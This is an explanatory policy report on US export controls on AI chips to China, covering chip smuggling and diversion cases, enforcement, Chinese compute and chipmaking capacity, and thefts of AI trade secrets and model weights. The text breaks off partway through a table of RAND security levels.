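Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that it made no sense to keep chips out of China but let Chinese companies do what they like with them in Malaysia (Fernholz, *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*). Chinese companies valued this access abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reported.

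### Subsidiaries and shell companies

BIS put Inspur, China's largest server maker, on the Entity List in 2023, but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that Inspur had used some of them to get around the sanctions. BIS also alleged that Inspur had illegally obtained restricted hardware for customers, including some tied to China's military.

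Managers can also leave a sanctioned company and start another. After the US sanctioned the supercomputer maker Sugon, some of its managers founded Nettrix, which became one of China's largest AI server makers and worked with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft, according to The Decoder, which cites a New York Times investigation. BIS added Nettrix to its export control list in March 2025 for helping to supply Sugon with American technology. China's foreign ministry called the listings an abuse meant to "unjustly suppress Chinese enterprises", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

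A subsidiary or new company that BIS has not listed can legally buy goods that need no licence, but not on behalf of a listed company while concealing the real customer. The suspended Affiliates Rule would automatically cover majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies, but not a firm owned by a listed company's former managers.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, made by TSMC. TSMC needed a US licence to make such chips for Huawei, because the foreign direct product rule had covered Huawei since 2020.

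TSMC told the US government about a possible violation and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, according to an April 2025 Reuters report that CNAS cites. Under US export rules, a company can owe a civil fine even if it didn't know who the real customer was.

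Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That is ten times the number of Ascend 910B processors that Representative Moolenaar expected Huawei's Chinese manufacturer to make in 2025. Deceiving a foundry once can therefore supply more processors than years of smuggling, although Huawei still had to package each die with memory.

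### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company and rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In 2022 Nvidia introduced Alibaba to a woman who later became a senior Megaspeed executive, so that Alibaba could rent computing power from her business, according to a report by The Information described in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. The introduction came before the US restricted the chips.

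US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. BIS agents inspected Megaspeed around that time and interviewed the executive, who left the company in August. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

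The main public evidence against Megaspeed is the gap between the number of Nvidia processors it imported and the number Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000. Epoch AI's database includes the remaining 50,000 as possible smuggling, but they might have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not counted. Nvidia and Jensen Huang have vouched for Megaspeed's data centres, saying that Nvidia staff had visited them. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that another company with links to the former executive had been involved in smuggling Nvidia chips to a data centre in Shanghai.

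That month the case became a political scandal because of Huang's relationship with the former executive, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The New York Times reported that she had been in contact with China's main spy agency for more than a year. The claim that she worked for the agency is unconfirmed, and China calls the accusation "groundless".

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Five of them were Megaspeed's owner or affiliates, and the sixth was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting or would divert advanced chips. This is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

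Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. An unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* said Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power, and held some of their assets as security. Company records support part of this account, showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment to Apex in June 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. The source said such prepayments are common in the industry, and a payment for computing power doesn't show that Apex helped move any chips.

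Critics also questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying chips. BIS had left out "Footnote 4", which would have extended the restriction to more foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, argued that the listing might therefore not cover Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. According to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made.

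BIS appears to be right about the most powerful chips, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that Megaspeed may still be able to buy some weaker foreign-made processors and networking chips. Malaysia has further limited Megaspeed's options by advising data centres in the country not to give the seven companies space or services.

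The timing of BIS's listing of Megaspeed is harder to defend. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said other departments had been pushing for a listing. Trump said Commerce had been careful not to upset China.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in published weights

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published technical evidence that Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips. He examined six open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. None of these companies is known to have had a licence for Blackwells.

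DePue's method relies on the random numbers that a developer puts into a model before training. A program generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the chip divides the work among many parallel workers. Blackwell chips have more processing units than Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, so they divide the work differently. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same numbers go into positions 1, 41 and 81.

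Training overwrites most of these numbers, but some survive, for instance in parts of the model reserved for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers. He then checked each result against weights he had not used in the search.

The evidence of Blackwell use is strongest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly, while an older H100 reproduced none. For DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). That fits DeepSeek's use of H800s, a version of the H100, to train V3.

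DePue also tested his method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. That result alone is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, but the individual matches are far too close to be chance. DePue calculated that random variation would produce a match of about 8 standard deviations at most, and the best match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385.

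A specially configured AMD chip could produce the same layout as an Nvidia Blackwell. DePue ruled out AMD chips for V4-Flash from small differences in how AMD and Nvidia chips do arithmetic. He couldn't rule them out for the other five models, but a developer would have had to switch off about half of each AMD chip for no obvious reason. AMD's chip also needs a US licence for export to China.

The study doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, where the chips were or who owned them. It identifies the chips that generated a model's initial weights, but the developer could have trained the model on different chips. DePue's report states these limits, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). The Vanguard found no comment from the four developers.

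DePue's estimates of the number of chips are much weaker than his identification of their type. He calculates that the five largest training runs would have needed about 12,000 Blackwells, assuming the chips that generated the starting numbers also did the training. For V4-Flash alone, he estimates between 250 and 4,500. The total is a third of the number reportedly available to ByteDance in Malaysia, so the developers could have rented that many without smuggling any. But Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays an anonymous claim that DeepSeek's suppliers installed Blackwells in other countries, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China.

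Independent checking of DePue's results is incomplete. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed them, but he does not name the researchers, and both companies compete with the developers he studied. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips by 14 November, and the public files lacked data for two of the six models. Developers could also defeat the method in future by generating the starting numbers on a different chip.

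### How BIS looks for diverted chips

BIS has few people to inspect the places where chips might go missing. In 2024, one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. BIS's total budget was $191 million in mid-2025, when the White House asked Congress to raise it to $313 million.

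In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised. This can expose a buyer whose supposed data centre is an empty office. But the visit only shows where the chips are that day, so a smuggler can move them after the inspectors leave. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to find.

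CNAS wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. One way to do this uses the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied.
3. The server measures the round trip and calculates the greatest possible distance to the chip, which is half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed.

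Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it can be at most 300 kilometres of cable away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light, so it is very hard to make a distant chip appear close.

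A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a busy network or an indirect cable can delay the reply from a chip that is where it should be. The test also needs trusted servers close to the chips, and it works badly near borders. A chip that answers a server in Hanoi within 3 milliseconds could be in Vietnam or southern China. If a thief extracts the chip's secret key, a device near the server can answer in its place. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it never answers, although investigators would then know which buyer to question.

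In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. An optional check will mostly cover honest customers, so CNAS suggested that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of export licences. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips. But tracking could make Chinese buyers warier of American chips, and Fernholz reports that fear of surveillance technology is one theory for why Beijing held up H200 imports.

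Location checks can't detect prohibited rentals, because the chips stay where the exporter said they would be. Finding these rentals depends on the data centres' checks on their customers, which chip sellers are expected to obtain under the November rule.

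## Do the controls slow Chinese frontier AI?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI developers, but nobody has measured by how much. Measuring this would require knowing how capable Chinese models would be today, and how many people would use them, if Chinese companies had been free to buy any chip since 2022.

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly six to eight months, but that lag doesn't show whether the controls slow Chinese developers. They might have trailed anyway, because American companies started earlier and spend more. They might trail by much more if they couldn't learn from published research and the outputs of American models. The controls can also widen the gap without slowing China. Chips are scarce everywhere, so one that Nvidia doesn't sell to Alibaba can go to Microsoft instead.

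The effect on individual chips is easier to estimate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) compares Nvidia's best chips with the best ones it could export. The 2025 rules limited exports to a performance level Nvidia had passed in 2020, and the January 2026 change raised the limit to a level it had passed in 2024. The calculation assumes that the controls work and that nobody else sells comparable chips, so it gives the largest effect the rules could have.

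### How much compute do Chinese companies have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips from every source ChinaTalk could find, mostly to the end of 2025. The table gives these figures in H100-equivalents, with a separate estimate for the H200s that Nvidia sold to China under licence from August to October 2026.

| Source | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older stock (foreign chips bought legally, 2020–2025) | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
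| Licensed H200s, August–October 2026 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 96,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Chinese chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |

The figures in the H200 row are Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales divided by assumed prices of $40,000, $30,000 and $25,000 per chip. Without that row, the total is about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, roughly the sums of the low and high columns. The four estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, unless the individual ranges are too narrow.

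The table's range for rented compute may well be too narrow. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only estimate that Chinese companies might be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud providers. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because they are so far from the engineers. But the chips in a training run only need to be close to one another, so Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

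Some chips could appear in two rows. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors, about 111,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, belong in the rented row if they are in another Southeast Asian data centre that serves Chinese customers. The chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may include some from the servers in the Super Micro case. Rented chips also count towards their owners' holdings, so adding China's 2.8 million to the American cloud companies' holdings would count them twice.

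A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated how many chips would be needed for the work that Chinese models do, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Its author admits to a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck.

These totals allow a rough estimate of the missing compute. China and the other destinations covered by the October 2023 rule had accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before it took effect. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, they would have owned 4 million. They actually had about 1.8 million including smuggled chips, or 2.8 million including rented ones. With chip sales doubling every nine months, the shortfall equals roughly five to ten months of growth. The delay in capability need not be as long, and Beijing might have favoured domestic chips even without the controls.

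### What can Chinese chipmakers produce?

Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese compute in the table. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they were equivalent to only about 70,000 H100s. Cambricon sold 170,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, but that it competes with Huawei for factory capacity and scarce memory.

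Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 total depends on four supplies of memory:

| Huawei processor | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
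| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Together these processors would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. The Huawei figure may be too high. World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年* reports that in September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, expected mass production of the 950DT to begin around the end of the year or early in 2027. If Huawei delivers no 950DTs in 2026, its output would fall to about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

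Memory is the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make this memory in volume. At CXMT, the country's largest maker of working memory, only 20–30% of the newest high-bandwidth memory passes inspection, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

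The ban on advanced lithography machines limits what each chip can do. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits about 224 million with the process Nvidia is moving to. Huawei could make up for this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies is:

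yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre phone chip and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would yield only 12%. The formula also explains why Huawei cut its AI dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres in 2026. The smaller size would raise the yield from 18% to 35% and fit more dies on each wafer.

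SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. But its capacity is growing. SemiAnalysis conservatively forecasts 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thinks Huawei needs at most 20,000 a month to make millions of dies. SMIC could therefore make far more dies than Huawei has memory for.

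Forecasts for 2027 depend mostly on high-bandwidth memory. CXMT plans to expand, and SemiAnalysis expects the company to increase the wafers it devotes to this memory from 30,000 a month in 2026 to 55,000 in 2027. Huawei will present its own memory design at a conference in February 2027, according to World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠*, but a conference paper is weak evidence of mass production. Huawei also plans to have its next chip, the 960DT, ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

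Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful on paper as Huawei's in 2027, up from about 7 times in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. That forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's 2026 production, so the actual percentage will probably be higher.

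### One Huawei system against one Nvidia system

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C processors, while Nvidia's closest equivalent, the NVL72, has 72 Blackwell chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit operations per second | About 290 quadrillion | About 180 quadrillion |
| Total memory bandwidth | About 1,230 TB/s | About 580 TB/s |
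| Connection speed per chip | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Power | About 560 kW | About 145 kW |

The power figures are 2025 estimates by outside engineers. On these figures, Huawei's system is about 1.6 times as fast but uses nearly four times the power, so each operation takes about 2.4 times as much energy. China can probably supply the extra electricity. The bigger problem is that the system also needs more than five times as many processors, which China is short of.

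Huawei's newer system connects 8,192 chips. They can't all communicate at full speed at once, so software has to keep related work on neighbouring chips. Epoch AI points out that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

### Evidence of a shortage

Chinese developers have complained about a shortage of chips for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American companies could devote enormous amounts of compute to research. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller training run.

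The shortage has also delayed at least one model, DeepSeek's R2. DeepSeek tried to train it on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia chips.

Some companies have limited their sales. DeepSeek stopped letting business customers add credit for several weeks in early 2025 because it was short of servers. Z.ai limited daily sales of its coding subscription in January 2026 and raised the price the next month. Huawei said in September that it couldn't meet demand even in China, so it would keep foreign sales small, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

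Rationing alone is weak evidence, because developers outside China are short of compute too. Xu expects supply to catch up with demand only around 2029 worldwide, and later in China. Black-market prices are stronger evidence. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that, and give up Nvidia's technical support, if they had enough legal alternatives.

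### Evidence that developers can manage

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on H800s, which Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. It saved compute with a design called mixture of experts. V3's 671 billion parameters are divided into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Only about 37 billion parameters are used at a time, so each training step requires far less calculation. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and it partly made up for the slower connections by programming the chips to calculate while data was still moving between them.

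*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to learn such methods. Chinese companies made four of the eight leading models in June 2026, which gives the argument some support. But DeepSeek published its methods, and an American company with ten times the chips can use them too. The H800 also calculated nearly as fast as the H100, so DeepSeek's success with it is better evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed than that chips don't matter.

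Sales of Chinese chips are growing quickly too. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic suppliers will take nearly 90% of the Chinese market for high-end AI chips in 2026. However, they could reach that share without buyers getting the chips they need, because Beijing has held back imports of the H200. Epoch AI found that domestic chips had never been the main chips used by leading Chinese developers.

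### What have economists measured?

The best evidence that export restrictions encourage Chinese innovation comes from a 2007 American rule restricting goods with possible military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that imported the restricted goods with companies that imported goods the US had only just left off the list. The affected companies increased research spending by 49.1% and patenting by 41.3%. The two groups were similar before the rule, so the restriction probably caused much of the difference. But patenting an ordinary industrial product is much easier than replacing an ASML machine, and patents don't show whether a company can manufacture anything in volume.

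Other results point the opposite way. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares changes in restricted fields with changes in other fields over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). American patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in the restricted fields, while applications from Chinese and other foreign inventors there did not fall significantly. So less American technology reached China through patents, and there was no clear sign that Chinese inventors made up for it.

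Restrictions can also send Chinese buyers to other countries. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, combined a list of US restrictions with monthly trade data and found that American chip exports to China fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. Controls on this equipment therefore need allies' cooperation to work, though some of the machines may have gone to factories making older chips.

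A 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American suppliers affected by the controls ended relationships with Chinese customers and didn't replace them, and that their revenue, profitability and employment fell, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. CEPA, another Washington think tank, gives the study's estimate of their lost market value as $130 billion.

It is less clear that these losses hurt American research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that the affected companies increased research spending and patenting more than a comparison group. It suggests that the AI boom may explain the difference, in which case the study can't isolate the effect of the controls. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, simulates what American chipmakers would lose if their sales to China fell by various amounts,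 up to a complete ban. It's a useful warning about industries with few other customers, but Nvidia now sells little in China and has more orders than it can fill.

### Do the controls backfire?

Critics say the controls hasten the self-sufficiency they are meant to prevent. They can cite Xu, who said in September 2026 that China could not let others decide whether to sell it chips, and that the way forward was complete self-sufficiency.

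Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. On this view, China would be building the industry anyway, and the controls only deny it foreign chips and machines in the meantime.

But as long as Chinese internet companies could buy Nvidia's chips, they had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software, and many could ignore the state programme. The controls gave them a reason to support it.

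So the controls have probably increased China's effort, but they would backfire only if they left China with more or better chips than it would otherwise have had. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory look unlikely to do that before 2030, because without them SMIC could have bought advanced lithography machines and Huawei could have kept buying Korean memory. Even in Epoch's optimistic calculation, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

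The argument is stronger for finished chips. Refusing to sell China an H20 gives Huawei another customer without reducing its output. Huawei currently can't meet the demand it already has, so the extra demand helps it less than critics suggest, though it will help more once Chinese memory production grows.

Huawei is also putting its effort where the controls are weakest. It plans to stack two layers of circuits, which packs more transistors into the same area without better lithography. US export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an AI processor until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack circuits in 2028 with a more advanced process.

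### Training, serving users and military work

The controls can't stop China from training one very large model. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed. Those chips would be little more than 1% of China's estimated compute, yet the largest known Chinese training run used only about a fifth as many operations. China's chips are spread across many companies, some are poorly suited to training, and most are used for other work. Developers also need compute for experiments to decide what to train, and a team that can run fewer experiments will probably find fewer improvements.

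A chip shortage matters more when millions of people use a model, because every answer takes more compute. China still runs AI on a huge scale, with Chinese models processing around 500 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, as Huawei estimates in *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026). Domestic chips are also more competitive for running models than for training them, because memory speed matters more. At the prices Epoch assumes, Huawei's 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but less than a third of the calculating power. The shortage probably limits Chinese AI services more abroad than at home, since Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign data centres.

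The controls probably make little difference to most military uses. An army unit can run an open-weight model on a single server to sort reports or identify ships, and smugglers have moved thousands of chips. Searching years of intercepted messages or training a large military model would take far more compute. But the government could give the army priority for the chips China already has and leave civilian companies to cope with the shortage.

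## How are model weights and trade secrets stolen, and how are they protected?

A developer without enough chips to train a frontier model could try to steal someone else's. No company or government had publicly confirmed such a theft by early December 2026. But courts and prosecutors have dealt with several thefts of the knowledge behind AI systems and chips, which is much easier to carry out of a building than a huge file of weights.

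### What a spy can take

Weights are the most immediately useful thing to steal because they let the thief skip the training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

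The thief also needs chips to run the model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has just enough to hold the model, and two servers would hold it comfortably. An intelligence agency could easily find two servers, but offering the model to millions of people would take many thousands of chips. Stolen weights also go out of date. The thief can remove the safeguards and retrain the model for other tasks, but doesn't learn how to build its successor.

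Training methods stay useful for longer than model weights because they may work again on the next model. A secret technique that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability helps a training run as much as doubling the number of chips, so it is especially attractive to a developer that can't buy more chips.

Processor designs are of limited use to China because its factories can't make transistors as small as TSMC's. Designs for linking chips together are more useful, since Huawei makes up for weaker processors by connecting more of them. Manufacturing methods for memory may be the most useful, because memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else.

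Some knowledge exists mainly in employees' heads, such as which experiments failed or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. A rival can usually hire these employees legally, but it can't legally use their former employer's trade secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a company can't lock such insights in a single file, and that some can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen.

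### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The original indictment alleged that he pasted material into the Notes app on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

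While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his badge at Google to make it look as if Ding was at work.

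Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

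On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Linwei Ding's seven espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution.

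The case suggests that Google's defences against its own staff were weak at the time, but it is poor evidence of a Chinese government operation. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept uploading files for about a year.

### Memory and chip factories

South Korean cases involve knowledge more directly useful to China's chip industry. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people over the leak of a newer generation of Samsung's memory technology to the same company. They alleged that before leaving for CXMT, one engineer had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which network monitoring software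 can't detect.

CXMT's high-bandwidth memory uses chips of this general kind, so if the allegations are true, the stolen methods may eventually help Huawei more than a blueprint of an Nvidia processor would.

Thefts sometimes benefit companies outside China. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. The prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, sell more machines to TSMC.

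### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with researchers. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model whose performance approached GPT-4's. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and perhaps both, as a permanent loss of control over a model that was then among the best. There is no public evidence that a foreign government was behind either leak.

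A hacker also broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only slightly reassuring. A company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, or may notice and prefer not to announce the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public.

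### What China accuses the United States of

China says American spies steal its technology too. In December 2024 its national cyber emergency centre accused a suspected US intelligence agency of taking trade secrets from an institute that designs advanced materials and from a large energy and digital technology company. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long intrusion into the centre that keeps China's standard time.

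Outsiders can't check most of these claims because the technical evidence comes from Chinese agencies. But the general accusation is credible. In 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents described an NSA operation inside Huawei's network that accessed the source code of some of its products.

American spies have less reason to steal Chinese weights, since most known Chinese frontier models are free to download, as *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes. Unreleased models and training methods would be better targets. If China adopts its draft export controls and developers publish fewer weights, the unpublished ones will become more valuable to steal.

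### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 framework, based on interviews with 32 experts and a review of published sources, lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Four groups concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, using stolen passwords, breaking the system that checks them, and bypassing the main defences by finding a badly protected copy. Another covers weaknesses specific to AI, such as compromised machine-learning software. The other four are eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical break-ins; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a spy among job applicants. Personal contacts can matter too, which is why the suspected intelligence link at Megaspeed alarmed officials.

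RAND defines five classes of attacker and a matching security level (SL) for each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who accessed what |
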